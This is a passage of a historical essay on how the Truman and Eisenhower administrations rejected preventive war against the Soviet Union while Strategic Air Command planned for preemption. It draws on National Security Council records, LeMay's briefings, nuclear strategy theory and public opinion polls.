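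The New Look directly addressed the problem Eisenhower had described in September 1953. If nuclear weapons could deter the Soviet Union at a price the country could pay indefinitely, it did not have to choose between war and dictatorship. Robert Cutler, who ran the council's meetings as Eisenhower's special assistant, similarly thought that continuing Truman's policy for long enough might break the free world economically and provoke it "through frustration into armed conflict." Eisenhower did not write down that the New Look had settled his question, so this explanation is partly a guess. But it would explain why his answer to reporters in August 1954 did not mention the cost of arms, which had been his main reason for considering war the previous September.

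### A ban that Eisenhower wanted removed

At the same October meeting, Eisenhower declined to rule out using force against the Soviet bloc. Paragraph 43-c of the draft of NSC 162 stated that the United States should not initiate aggressive actions involving force against Soviet bloc territory. The State Department wanted this flat ban, but Wilson, the Joint Chiefs, CIA director Allen Dulles (the secretary of state's brother) and Harold Stassen, who ran the foreign aid program, wanted the paragraph removed.

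Eisenhower said he too would prefer to remove the paragraph. He pointed out that any proposal to use force against Soviet bloc territory, "whether overt or covert," would have to come before the council first. The council then struck the paragraph.

The paragraph would have forbidden much more than preventive war. It ruled out a raid by a few agents into Eastern Europe as well as a nuclear attack on Moscow, so the CIA's director had an obvious reason to oppose it. Eisenhower's mention of covert force suggests that he was thinking about such raids too. His response is therefore not clear evidence that he was tempted by preventive war, even though he had thought about the subject over the summer and in September, which had ended less than a month earlier.

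Eisenhower also disliked binding himself in advance. A year later he told the council he was tired of abstractions and wanted to deal with specific problems. Removing the paragraph left the decision to him, and he did not decide to use force. Removing it is weak evidence that he wanted a war, but it shows that in October 1953 he was not ready to adopt a rule against starting one.

Eisenhower also said at that meeting that he doubted anyone in the room thought victory over the Soviets in a global war would be too expensive, which sounds very different from what he later said in public. The council was arguing about the defense budget, and he may have meant only that the country would pay whatever it took if a war came. In the same discussion, Allen Dulles reported that the Soviets could launch an atomic attack on the United States the next day if they were willing to use everything they had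 and take the risk.

### "That is war"

By the summer of 1954 people were again publicly suggesting preventive war. On 11 August an NBC reporter told Eisenhower that some of the suggestions came from "people in high places" and asked what he thought.

Eisenhower said in *The President's News Conference* (1954) that he had first heard the term "preventive war" in the early days of Hitler. He took it to mean, if it meant anything, a quick police action now to avoid a cataclysm later. He thought nuclear weapons had made this impossible, because such a war would leave several cities in ruins, with many thousands of people dead, injured and mangled, and no transport or sanitation. "That isn't preventive war; that is war," he said. He didn't believe there was such a thing as preventive war, and he would not listen seriously to anyone who talked about it.

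Eisenhower's estimate of several ruined cities was reasonable if he meant American ones. The Soviet Union had about 150 bombs in 1954. If SAC had destroyed nine-tenths of them in a surprise attack, 15 would have been left. If half of those had reached their targets, the middle of the range NSC-68 suggested for planning, seven or eight American cities could have been hit. Eisenhower also had reason to doubt that fighter aircraft could do much about fast bombers. The previous September he had asked Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about a test near Seattle in which a new American B-52 had easily outrun an F-86 interceptor. Radford admitted the doubts were justified. The Soviet bombers of 1954 were slower than the B-52, but Wilson told the same meeting that no program could ever give the country a complete defense.

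Part of Eisenhower's answer depended on how he defined preventive war. An advocate could have dropped the word "preventive" and still argued that it was better to lose several cities in 1954 than most of them in 1960. To answer that, Eisenhower needed a reason to think the later war would not happen. He gave one a few minutes later, in reply to a different question. He listed the conflicts that had cooled since he took office, in Korea, Indochina, Iran and Egypt, and said that if the free world used its intelligence and wealth well, "there will be no war." He never connected the two answers, but together they make a stronger argument, that a war in 1954 would certainly destroy cities, while good policy could avoid a later one.

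Chalmers Roberts of the *Washington Post* noted that Eisenhower had given only military reasons for his opposition and asked whether he had others. Eisenhower replied with a story from an Arthur Conan Doyle novel. A former monk said he had left the church for seven reasons, the first being that he was thrown out, and his listeners decided they didn't need to hear the other six. Eisenhower said there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else," but that he had seen no point in going further because the idea was so unthinkable in present conditions.

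The point of the joke is that if one objection is decisive, the others are unnecessary. Eisenhower followed that logic, so in his fullest public statement of his refusal he mentioned moral reasons without saying what they were. Truman had emphasized the moral objection in his broadcast of September 1950, when he called preventive war a weapon of dictators and said nothing about Soviet retaliation. By 1954 the Soviet arsenal was about thirty times as large as in 1950, and a president could discuss the danger of retaliation openly without seeming to doubt American strength.

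### Radford's deadline

Three months after the press conference, the Joint Chiefs told Eisenhower that time was running out. Radford presented their case to the National Security Council on 24 November 1954, as recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 225th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954). He said that once the Soviet Union reached a nuclear balance with the United States, the Americans could no longer count on fear to keep it from starting a general war, and the Chiefs could no longer guarantee a successful outcome. The Chiefs believed that Moscow would eventually force a showdown, and that the United States could expect one by 1959 or 1960 if it went on simply reacting to communist moves.

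Radford said that until the Soviets had plenty of nuclear weapons, the Chiefs could guarantee that the United States would come out of a war successfully. He did not say what success would look like or how many people would die. The Harmon report and the 1950 study of bomber losses had been far more cautious, but the American arsenal had since grown much larger and now included hydrogen bombs.

Radford's argument was an almost pure expression of the preventive motive, but he stopped short of recommending preventive war. He said the Joint Chiefs could not suggest specific courses of action because these could not be purely military. Cutler understood him to be asking the United States to run greater risks of war "without, however, actually trying to provoke such a war."

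Dulles then asked what greater risks could achieve. He agreed that the American position was getting generally worse in one respect, the approach of a nuclear balance. But he argued that nothing the United States did around the edges of the Soviet bloc would stop the Soviet arsenal from growing. Stopping it would require action against the Soviet Union "in Russia itself." He guessed that the military really wanted to tell the Soviets to restore freedom to Czechoslovakia by a certain date "or else," and asked whether he was right.

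Radford did not give him a clear answer. He said he could reply only in a negative way, and began to talk about a French general's views on North Africa. The meeting then turned into a quarrel over whether North Africa was a military or a political question.

Dulles had found a serious weakness in the case for a showdown. Even if the ultimatum worked and the Soviets left Czechoslovakia, they would still have their bombs and go on building more. The United States would have risked a nuclear war without doing anything about its main problem. To be worth the risk, a showdown had to concern the weapons themselves. Russell's ultimatum had at least met that test, since he wanted the Soviets to accept a world authority before they had a bomb. By 1954 the same demand would have meant asking them to give up an arsenal they already had and could use.

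Eisenhower was impatient with the discussion and said several times that he could see no fundamental difference between the departments. If American policy was as futile as Radford said, he added, the Soviets would have no need to go to war, because they could get what they wanted without one. This remark suggests that Eisenhower doubted the forecast on which the Chiefs had based their deadline, but it does not refute Radford. Symington had feared exactly that, a defeat without a war, and saw it as a reason to act sooner.

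The council discussed a study of how to use the few years left before both sides had abundant nuclear weapons. The study covered measures to strengthen the free world and divide the Soviet bloc "at the risk of but without being provocative of war."

### Writing the refusal into policy

Dulles developed his argument on 21 December 1954, when the council met to discuss a new statement of basic policy. General Nathan Twining, sitting in for Radford, had nothing to add to the Chiefs' written comments. Dulles began by saying that "of course we have ruled out preventive war," according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 229th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954), and then considered what the United States might do short of that.

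The United States could try to overthrow the communist governments of China and Eastern Europe. Dulles thought this would lead to general war. Even if it didn't, and the Soviet Union lost all its allies, Soviet nuclear forces would still be intact, and the American alliance would almost certainly fall apart because the allies "would never go along" with such actions. Or the United States could announce that it would treat the takeover of any other free country, such as Vietnam or Finland, as a cause for war. Dulles said this might succeed, but it would not reduce Soviet atomic strength either, and it too would be disastrous for the unity of the allies.

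Dulles also made a forecast, as Radford had, but his gave the United States a reason to wait. He expected nationalism to grow in Eastern Europe and China to become more independent of Moscow. Power within the Soviet bloc might then be spread so widely that no single government could decide on a sudden attack.

Humphrey agreed that preventive war was "obviously out." He proposed coexistence, with the United States defending a few vital areas and withdrawing from places it would not fight for. He was willing to give up India. Eisenhower objected that if India fell to the communists, the Middle East would follow, and that Humphrey was in effect calling for "a situation which would necessitate resort to preventive war."

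He said this four months after calling preventive war an impossibility. The minutes are a summary by the council's staff, and he may have used the term loosely to mean any desperate war. Still, he seems to have thought that the United States might be driven to fight if it lost enough ground. He argued for holding India so that the United States would never have to face that choice.

The paper under discussion was NSC 5440, published by the Office of the Historian as *Draft Statement of Policy Prepared by the National Security Council Planning Board* (1954). It projected that the Soviet Union would be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States within about five years. It said that only an agreement acceptable to both sides or "large-scale military action" could stop Soviet nuclear forces from growing, but that starting such action for this purpose was "not an acceptable course either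 to the U.S. or its major allies." Another paragraph rejected both preventive war and "acts intended to provoke war," for the allies as well as for the United States.

Task Force B had rejected preventive war by name. NSC 5440 left less room for argument about definitions because it described what it ruled out, a war to keep the Soviet Union from catching up. It also ruled out provoking the Soviets into firing first, which an official might otherwise have proposed as a way around the ban. It did not rule out striking when a Soviet attack seemed imminent, and American forces were increasingly preparing to do that.

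NSC 5440 also answered Radford. It argued that the power to cripple the United States would not tempt Moscow into a general war unless Moscow could also destroy or neutralize the American forces that would retaliate, so the remedy was to protect those forces. The paper predicted mutual deterrence, in which each side would be strongly inhibited from starting a general war, though one might still come through miscalculation or a Soviet technical breakthrough. It was less confident about smaller conflicts, and predicted that the communist powers would probably push harder for local expansion once they had plenty of nuclear weapons.

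The council's drafters put one passage in brackets, which they used for wording still in dispute. It warned that if the communist leaders concluded that the United States was bent on war, they might feel forced to start one. Bohlen had made a similar complaint in 1951 about the effects of American rearmament. The passage therefore proposed that the United States make clear, by what it said and did, that it did not intend to provoke a war.

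A later paper, the Office of the Historian's *National Security Council Report*, repeated the rejection in almost the same words. Written for "a time of relative nuclear parity", it called preventive war to reduce Soviet or Chinese military power unacceptable to the United States and its major allies.

### What he said in private and in public

Eisenhower told the public that he rejected preventive war because of the destruction it would cause at home, and his private remarks are consistent with this. He had written in July 1953 that a global war in defense of freedom was almost a contradiction in terms, and in September he doubted that interceptors could stop modern bombers. But in October he had also said that winning a global war would be worth the sacrifice. The American H-bomb tests of 1954 may have changed his mind, or he may always have thought that the country should make such a sacrifice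 only if someone else started the war.

Eisenhower's fear of a garrison state appears in the private record. He did not mention it when reporters asked about preventive war, and he could hardly have done so without explaining that it had once led him to consider one. It became a reason against preventive war only after the New Look made long-term deterrence look affordable.

The argument about allies was also made in private, and Dulles and Humphrey made it more clearly than Eisenhower did. His own position must be inferred from remarks about other subjects. In October 1953 he said that keeping Western Europe out of communist hands was a "sine qua non," because losing it would hopelessly upset the world balance of power. That belief gave him good reason to avoid a war in which the Soviet army might occupy Western Europe, or one that the allies would refuse to join. In public he described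 all this only as "political."

Constitutional limits are hard to find in either the press conference or the internal planning records. Congress has the power to declare war, but Eisenhower did not mention this at the press conference, and in October 1953 he said the National Security Council would have to decide on the use of force against the Soviet bloc. Task Force A did discuss the workings of American government, but out of worry that they might delay retaliation in an atomic war. The disputed passage in NSC 5440 came a little closer, though its concern was more political than legal. It warned against provocative acts that would lose the government the support it needed at home if it ever had to fight.

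## How did planning shift from preventive war to preemption?

Truman and Eisenhower refused to start a war to stop the Soviet Union from catching up, but neither promised to let the Soviets strike first. NSC-68 had recommended striking first if a Soviet attack was demonstrably on its way. In the 1950s, Strategic Air Command based much of its planning on that exception and prepared to destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if it had warning of an attack.

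Like General Anderson, LeMay believed that no defense could stop every bomber. Richard Rhodes's 1995 New Yorker article *The General and World War III* describes a November 1945 speech in which LeMay concluded that the country needed a force ready to retaliate. But if deterrence failed, retaliation would destroy the enemy's cities only after American cities had been destroyed, which gave LeMay a reason to want to strike first.

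Some people still wanted the United States to start a war at a time of its choosing. In the spring of 1953, a committee under James Doolittle, a retired Air Force general, proposed giving the Soviets two years to come to terms and attacking them if they did not. Eisenhower's policy ruled this out, which left the option of striking first on warning of a Soviet attack.

### Blunting and the airfields

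The Joint Chiefs put blunting, the bombing of Soviet nuclear forces, at the top of their target list in August 1950, as David Alan Rosenberg explains in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994). A year earlier they had added "retardation" targets, such as refineries and power plants, whose loss would slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe. According to Njolstad, the code name for blunting was Bravo.

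Blunting greatly lengthened the target list, because a bomber can move to any airfield with a suitable runway. In January 1954 LeMay spoke of bombing all of Russia's roughly 600 airfields, about four for every Soviet atomic bomb. By 1955 planners had identified about 960 airfields as possible targets, and Rosenberg writes that this greatly increased estimates of how many weapons the United States needed. Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) lists airfields and "complexes" separately, and even its version with a restricted allocation of weapons has 1,209 aiming points.

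Cities stayed on the target list after airfields were added. By 1955 planners expected an American atomic campaign to destroy 118 of the 134 major Soviet cities and kill 60 million people in the Soviet Union and its allies. That was more than twenty times the deaths the Harmon report had forecast in 1949.

### One blow in two hours

The Joint Chiefs wanted SAC to attack Soviet airfields first, then advancing troops, and finally cities and government centers. LeMay wanted to hit everything at once. He explained why in a lecture at the National War College on 28 January 1954 (edited transcript, Montgomery 1954). His charts showed bombers crossing the Soviet border from every side at the same moment and reaching their last targets two hours later. The defenders would have no time to move their fighters between regions or refuel them for a second flight.

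About thirty officers saw a similar briefing at SAC headquarters in March. MacKenzie's *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion* describes the "optimum plan" on the charts. Under it, 735 bombers would reach the Soviet early-warning radars at the same time. Stars on the charts marked where their bombs would fall. William Moore, a Navy captain, wrote up the briefing three days later. The title of his memorandum in the National Security Archive, *A Smoking Radiating Ruin at the End of Two Hours* (1954), comes from his impression of what the attack would leave of Russia.

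This plan was awkward for a country reacting to an imminent attack. LeMay told the War College that the ideal strike assumed "world conditions would permit us to mass our entire force" overseas beforehand. The first squadrons would start moving 12 to 24 hours after the order. A government could allow for that delay if it had picked the date of the strike, but not if it expected Soviet bombers within hours. SAC had hundreds of other plans, including strikes flown entirely from North America, but they would have put fewer bombers over the Soviet Union at once.

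Rosenberg points out that striking all the targets at once also made the Joint Chiefs' order of priority almost meaningless. The plan would have destroyed the cities even if the president wanted only to stop the Soviet bombers.

### When would LeMay have attacked?

After the lecture a Marine colonel asked LeMay how likely he was to destroy the Soviet atomic force on the ground. LeMay called it his most difficult task and said he could not give a specific answer. He described American intelligence as "pretty sorry" and did not think it would ever be able to report that a certain number of aircraft would leave a certain field at a certain time to attack the United States, so somebody would have to decide on less evidence. He thought the moment for launching could fall anywhere between an intelligence report that the Soviets intended to attack and the first bomb landing on the United States.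 He did not know when it would be, and said that he moved when he was told.

In 1957 LeMay reportedly sounded much less obedient. Robert Sprague, an electronics manufacturer on Eisenhower's committee on civil and continental defense, had him stage an alert and found that SAC needed more than six hours to get into the air, longer than Soviet bombers needed to cross the North Pole. LeMay was not worried, because he had reconnaissance aircraft over the Soviet Union around the clock. He said that if he saw the Russians massing their planes, he would destroy them before they took off. Sprague objected that this was not national policy, and remembered LeMay answering, "It's my policy. That's what I'm going to do." In another version, LeMay said that his job was to make it possible for the president to change his policy, which is a claim about preparing options rather than a threat to disobey. Sprague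 kept the exchange to himself for twenty years, so its exact wording is uncertain.

LeMay's remarks to larger audiences are better evidence. Clodfelter, in *Solidifying the Foundation*, quotes him telling his commanders in January 1956 that if the United States could not prevent war on acceptable terms, the Air Force had to win it "no matter how it starts." In April he told the National War College that "we are at war now." Rhodes rightly argues that this blurred the line between prevention and preemption, because if the war has already begun, any American strike is a response to it. General Anderson had used similar reasoning in 1947.

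Rhodes goes further and suggests that LeMay used reconnaissance flights to provoke the Soviets into an alert that would justify a full attack. One pilot, Hal Austin, recalled LeMay saying after a 1954 flight that if they did it right, "we can get World War III started." Austin took it as a joke at the time. After LeMay retired, he told Austin that the country would have been much better off if the war had started back then. The later remark is good evidence of what LeMay wished in old age, but the flights also had an ordinary purpose, since SAC badly needed photographs of its targets.

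### Warning, alert forces and quick authority

A country planning a preventive war can take its time moving bombers, and its president can take weeks to decide. A preemptive attack has to happen between the first sign of an enemy attack and the takeoff of the enemy's bombers. In the early 1950s that window looked fairly long, because the CIA thought the Soviet Union would need a month to assemble and deliver its small stock of bombs. The window would shrink as the Soviets learned to prepare faster.

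Warning is the hardest requirement to meet, because real attacks are so rare that even a good warning system will mostly produce false alarms. Suppose the Soviets are preparing an attack in one week out of 10,000. American intelligence detects 95 percent of real preparations, but it also mistakes something harmless for an attack in one peaceful week out of 1,000, or about once in 19 years. In a million weeks, there would be 100 real attacks, 95 correct warnings and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one warning in eleven would be real. A president could wait for more evidence, but each hour of waiting would give real attackers another hour to take off.

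The bombers also had to be ready. SAC planned to scatter them in the air and to other airfields if it had warning, and LeMay said in 1954 that it could get half the force away with two hours' notice and 80 to 90 percent with five to six. By the end of the decade, the number of weapons the United States could launch depended heavily on readiness. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which combined the services' nuclear plans, was finished in December 1960. It would have launched 1,685 weapons with 15 minutes' warning and 3,267 with 14 hours or more. But an enemy can't easily tell whether bombers with crews on board and engines running are there to survive an attack or to make one.

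The last requirement was authority to act quickly, and in the early 1950s the United States was poorly organized for that. Under NSC 30, a policy paper of September 1948, only the president could decide to use atomic weapons. The bombs still belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1950 LeMay sought a private arrangement with the officer at the Albuquerque storage base to "take the bombs" if Washington disappeared overnight. In an exercise in May 1953, planners allowed two hours for the president's simulated approval, and transport aircraft then took nearly 24 hours to fly simulated weapons to bombers in England. Truman had also promised Churchill in January 1952 that a strike from England would require British consent.

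Eisenhower gradually loosened the rules on using nuclear weapons. In December 1954, according to a memorandum from the White House (1954), he said that defending Western Europe against a full-scale Soviet attack would require using atomic weapons quickly. He thought the allies would have to leave NATO's supreme commander some discretion to respond before they had finished consulting. In 1956 he approved in advance the use of nuclear weapons for air defense, and in May 1957 he signed a broader authorization for emergencies, though the detailed instructions took until 1959. Rosenberg writes that further instructions, still secret in 1994, went to the theater commanders and the head of SAC in late 1959 and early 1960.

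In 1957, General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, had already written to Thomas Power, LeMay's successor at SAC, telling him he could order a "retaliatory attack" himself if there was no time for the president to decide. These permissions made it harder for the Soviets to paralyze the American forces by killing the president, but they also meant that more people could start a nuclear war by mistake. In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

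Both permissions concerned attacks that had already begun. The evidence that Eisenhower accepted striking before the Soviets did is less direct. He left the war plans almost unrestricted, partly, according to Rosenberg, because favoring retaliation over preemption would have helped the Democrats who accused him of weakness. The SIOP that officers completed in his last weeks in office could be carried out in retaliation or as "a preemptive measure." He evidently wanted to be able to strike first on warning, but he does not seem to have written down how certain the warning had to be.

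### Two sides that each fear the other will go first

At the War College, a student asked LeMay what would happen to his plans if the Russians also tried to destroy their enemy's air force on the ground. LeMay thought SAC would have enough warning to disperse, and admitted he believed the Russians could do the same. He did not discuss what might happen if each side saw the other dispersing and took it for the start of an attack.

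Suppose two countries both prefer peace. If war comes, the one that strikes first loses 40 million people, because it destroys many of the other's bombers, and the one that waits loses 100 million. Each government should then strike, even though it prefers peace, if it thinks the chance that the other is about to attack is above 40 percent, because its expected losses from waiting would exceed 40 million.

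Suppose two governments each see a 10 percent chance that the other will attack, and at first neither does anything. Then one of them, worried by a false radar report, loads its bombers as a precaution. The other sees this, raises its estimate to 30 percent and loads its own. The first now sees what it would expect to see before an attack, raises its estimate to 45 percent and strikes, although neither side wanted a war and neither made a mistake in its arithmetic. The second might have struck earlier if it had guessed how the first was reasoning.

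The outcome depends on how much each side gains by striking first. If both sides had protected their forces so well that the attacker would still lose 90 million people, each would need to be 90 percent sure that the other was attacking before it struck, and the same false radar report would probably not have started a war.

### Forces that could wait

Bernard Brodie distinguished preventive war from preemptive attack in *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959). He thought preventive war had lost most of its appeal as the Soviet Union became able to retaliate. Rovner, in *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?*, recalls that Brodie had judged as early as 1946 that nuclear weapons were too destructive to serve any policy. Soviet retaliation weakens the case for preventive war more than the case for preemption. A country considering preventive war has to weigh the bombs that would survive its attack against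 the chance that war will never happen if it holds off. It is difficult to be sure that an enemy is about to attack, but a country that is sure compares those surviving bombs with the enemy's whole force, and the more bombs the enemy has, the more the country may want to destroy some of them first.

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, which did research for the Air Force, worked on reducing the need to be sure that a Soviet attack was coming. In the early 1950s he and his colleagues studied where SAC should keep its bombers. Overseas bases were close to Soviet targets, but they were also close to Soviet bombers, and a surprise attack could have destroyed much of the force there. The RAND group wanted to keep the bombers in the United States and use foreign bases mainly for refueling. In 1954 LeMay said he also expected SAC to depend less on advance bases because they were more vulnerable.

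*Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) credits Wohlstetter and the people around him with distinguishing a first-strike capability, the power to disarm an enemy by attacking it, from a second-strike capability, the power to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A country with thousands of weapons can still lack a second-strike capability if they all sit on a few dozen airfields. In the example above, a second-strike force raises the threshold from 40 percent to 90 percent.

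The same group developed two practical measures. Underground silos protected missiles well enough that a president did not have to fire them before enemy missiles arrived. Under "fail-safe" procedures, bombers could take off on warning but would turn back at a set point unless they received a further order to continue, so a false alarm would waste fuel rather than start a war. Wohlstetter did not think the only choices were disarming and attacking, and in 1963 he called "Destroy the Russians or they'll destroy us" a counsel "of desperation, fear of the dark."

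Preemption then lost its appeal for much the same reason that preventive war had. In September 1963 Kennedy asked General Leon Johnson, who led a study of nuclear war for the NSC, whether American losses would be unacceptable even if the United States attacked first. Johnson said they would. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, concluded that preemption was not acceptable then or in 1968, but the war plan at the time still contained options for it. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, finds that neither superpower ever settled into believing that its vulnerability was permanent, and that both kept looking for ways to escape it.

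### Was preemption only preventive war renamed?

A critic could say that the officers who had lost the argument over preventive war got what they wanted by calling it preemption. Strategic Air Command would have bombed the same places with the same aircraft in either case. Its commander's favorite plan worked best if the United States chose the date, and he told audiences that the war had already begun.

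The terms "preemption" and "prevention" are a poor guide, because lawyers have used them no more consistently than officers and historians have. Gray notes that Daniel Webster held in 1842 that a country could strike first only if the threat left no time for anything else, while Elihu Root in 1914 would have let it act earlier, as a precaution. Gray regards Root's version as prevention.

A better test is whether the United States would have called off its attack if Soviet bombers had returned to their hangars. A government intent on preemption would have done so because it no longer had a reason to attack, while one that wanted a preventive war would have gone ahead and found the bombers easier to hit.

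That difference mattered a great deal militarily. In the summer of 1961, American officials studied a limited surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces. They thought it might leave the Soviets with two or fewer intercontinental missiles, and that Soviet retaliation could kill up to nine million Americans or 36 million Europeans. If the Soviet forces were on alert, many more of them would survive and could kill more than 100 million people in the United States and Western Europe. An enemy about to attack is usually on alert, so preemption means striking at nearly the worst moment. Anyone who expected war eventually therefore had a strong reason to want to strike earlier, on weaker evidence that an attack was coming.

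By this test, neither president's policy was preventive war. Both let the Soviet stockpile grow year after year, while a preventive war would have been meant to stop that growth. White likewise wrote of retaliation in his letter to Power. The difference is much harder to find at SAC, because the bombers' routes and targets did not depend on the president's reason for sending them.

It is unclear from the record how strictly a president would have applied the distinction between preemption and preventive war in a crisis. No American government of the 1950s received a warning of attack that it believed, and the policies that allowed for preemption did not specify how much evidence was required. That evidence could have ranged from loaded bombers on Soviet runways to a report that Moscow intended to attack, the earliest trigger LeMay mentioned. A president who launched on such a report alone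 would have been very close to starting a preventive war.

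## Did Americans refuse because starting a war was thought wrong?

The moral objection to a surprise attack on the Soviet Union was that the United States would be doing what Japan had done at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, when Japanese aircraft killed more than 2,400 Americans without a declaration of war. If anything, the American plans were worse, because they called for bombing cities rather than a naval base. The 2008 study for the Office of Net Assessment concludes that moral aversion to starting a war was probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly.

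People object partly to the deceit. According to that study, two countries have an understanding that they are at peace until one of them announces otherwise, and a surprise attack breaks it. But people also object to choosing war while peace is still possible. An ultimatum like Russell's would have given Moscow plenty of warning, and the West would still have started the war. In practice, an American government could not easily have given warning without spoiling its own plan, because the Soviets could then have scattered their bombers.

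### "Pearl Harbor in reverse"

This phrase is best known from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when President Kennedy and his advisers debated bombing Soviet missile sites in Cuba. *Pearl Harbor in Reverse* (Tierney 2007) compares the participants' memoirs with Kennedy's secret recordings of the meetings. The memoirs credit the Pearl Harbor comparison to the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, who supposedly passed a note saying he now knew how Tojo, the Japanese prime minister, had felt when he was planning that attack. Nobody has found the note. On the first day, Robert Kennedy favored an invasion and wondered aloud about staging a pretext for one. The CIA's director, John McCone, made the moral comparison on 17 October, and George Ball of the State Department pressed it the next day.

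Tierney cites no use of the phrase before 1962, so it is not evidence of what people thought under Truman or Eisenhower. Truman and NSC-68 made a similar objection in other words. Americans could also draw the opposite lesson from Pearl Harbor, that a country that waits to be attacked may not recover. The Crossroads board argued for striking first because of that fear.

The recordings also show a moral argument changing a president's mind. Before Ball spoke, Kennedy had raised several objections to warning Moscow, including that the Soviets might hide the missiles or threaten Berlin. Afterward he favored a warning, and he never seriously considered a surprise attack again. That made a blockade more attractive, because a strike after a warning would have had to be larger and would have been less certain to destroy the missiles. Tierney concludes that the comparison was enough to rule out a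 surprise attack, though other worries might also have been enough.

Even so, Kennedy's motives were mixed. On 22 October he said that an air strike would have brought "all the difficulties of Pearl Harbor" without finishing the job, and he counted the shock to the Western alliance among those difficulties. The same day, his brother suggested telling Congress and the public that a Pearl Harbor kind of operation was out of the question, so that they could avoid detailing why a strike was impractical.

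### Conscience, public opinion and cover

A norm, meaning a shared belief about what is acceptable, could have affected Truman and Eisenhower in several ways. They may have believed that starting a war was wrong. They may have had no moral objection but expected the public to punish a president who started one. Or they may have refused for practical reasons and used moral language because they could not state those reasons openly.

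Some senior officials clearly believed that starting a war was wrong. *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone, 2003) quotes Henry Stimson, the former secretary of war, who called preventive war "worse than nonsense" and wrote that "Americans as conquerors would be tragically miscast." George Marshall, who became secretary of defense in September 1950, argued that the moral advantage of not striking first outweighed any military advantage of doing so. John Foster Dulles wrote that no man should "arrogate to himself the power" to decide that mankind would benefit from the killing of tens of millions.

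Other Americans raised moral reasons for starting a war. James Burnham, an anti-communist writer, argued that a sudden blow was "morally obligatory" if it would save lives and shorten a war that was coming anyway. Eisenhower raised a similar question with Dulles in 1953 when he asked about a "duty to future generations." General Groves wrote in 1946 that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic," they would destroy the atomic weapons capacity of any country they did not fully trust, though he seems to have assumed that they were not.

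NSC-68 is the best evidence that officials worried about the public. In a passage Silverstone quotes, it said the United States could go to war only in response to aggression so clear and compelling that "the overwhelming majority of our people" would accept the use of force. But NSC-68 also predicted that most Americans would support a war once it began, so the worry was about lasting moral doubts rather than the next election. In 1962 the president's advisers hardly worried about how Americans would react to a surprise attack. They were more afraid that the public would think a blockade too weak.

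Moral language could also serve as cover. Robert Kennedy proposed using it that way, and Truman could not have voiced NSC-68's practical doubts in his 1950 broadcast. Advocates of striking first disguised their proposals too. Gentile writes that the American ideal of never throwing the first blow made them "cryptic," which fits General Anderson's talk of "defensive action" and the Crossroads board's odd use of "retaliation." People disguise a proposal only when they expect someone to object, so the norm had some force in arguments inside the government, though it affected what officers wrote more than what they planned.

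### What did the polls ask?

Scholars at the time were confident that the American public opposed preventive war. Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of power politics, wrote in 1948 that it was "abhorrent to democratic public opinion." He thought Americans needed a war to come "as a natural catastrophe or as the evil deed of another nation." Henry Kissinger wrote in 1955 that the idea seemed unreal because it was so contrary to the sense of the country.

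They were largely right about what Americans would say to a pollster. The table gives four Gallup questions collected by Silverstone.

| Date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January–2 February 1950 | Should the United States try to make a far more powerful bomb, or not take responsibility for one that could kill so many people at once? | Make it 73%, do not 18%, no opinion 9% |
| 9–14 July 1950 | "Do you think the United States should declare war on Russia now?" | Yes 15%, no 79%, no opinion 6% |
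| 26–31 August 1954 | Should the country go to war with Russia now, "while we still have the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs"? | Agree 13%, disagree 76%, no opinion 11% |
| 15–20 October 1954 | Can the West live more or less peacefully with the Russians, or is a major war bound to come sooner or later? | Peacefully 23%, major war 64%, no opinion 13% |

The August 1954 question is almost a definition of preventive war, and three-quarters of Americans rejected the idea. They did so despite distrusting Moscow. In the autumn of 1947, Gallup had found that three-quarters of Americans thought Russia wanted to dominate the world. Advocates of preventive war relied most on the premise that a major war was coming. If opinion did not shift much between August and October 1954, at least 40 percent of Americans accepted that premise but opposed starting a war while the United States was ahead.

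The July 1950 answers also suggest that respondents objected to more than surprise, since the question was about a declared war. The answers came seven weeks before Truman's broadcast, so the broadcast did not create that majority. Eisenhower may have enlarged the August 1954 majority, because Gallup asked its question about two weeks after his press conference on preventive war.

But none of these polls asked people for their reasons, as Silverstone points out. Someone could have answered no out of conscience, out of fear of Soviet bombs, or because the army was already losing in Korea. A general horror of killing is an unlikely explanation, since nearly three-quarters of respondents in the same years wanted the hydrogen bomb even when the question mentioned how many people it could kill.

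Opinion on using the atomic bomb in Korea was less settled. In August 1950, Gallup found the public opposed to it by 60 percent to 28. In December, with Chinese troops entering Korea in large numbers, Gallup asked an open question about what the United States should do. Frog in Well's *1950 Gallup Poll on Chinese Troops in Korea* (2006), which reproduces some of the answers, reports that 26 percent suggested using the atomic bomb if necessary, though not on Russia, and 2 percent suggested attacking Russia. Twenty-six percent is a large share for an answer people had to think of themselves. Many Americans were evidently willing to use the bomb in a war that others had begun, but very few thought of starting a war with the Soviet Union.

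Americans who reject preventive war in principle may still support it in a specific case. *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005) reports that in November 2003, 76 percent of Americans agreed that the United States should not attack countries that posed no imminent threat. When the question specified that the country was developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, 50 percent supported using force and 43 percent opposed it. When it named Iran, the split was 47 to 43. The 1954 question also named an enemy and a weapon, but a majority still opposed war. The norm may have been stronger in 1954, or people may have been more afraid of a country that could bomb them back. Polls from the period cannot separate the two explanations.

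### Do democracies fight preventive wars?

If democratic values prevented an American attack, they should have prevented attacks by other democracies too. In the 1992 article *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, which Silverstone summarizes, the political scientist Randall Schweller argued that they had. He claimed that nondemocratic states had started every preventive war by a great power, from Sparta's war against Athens to Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941.

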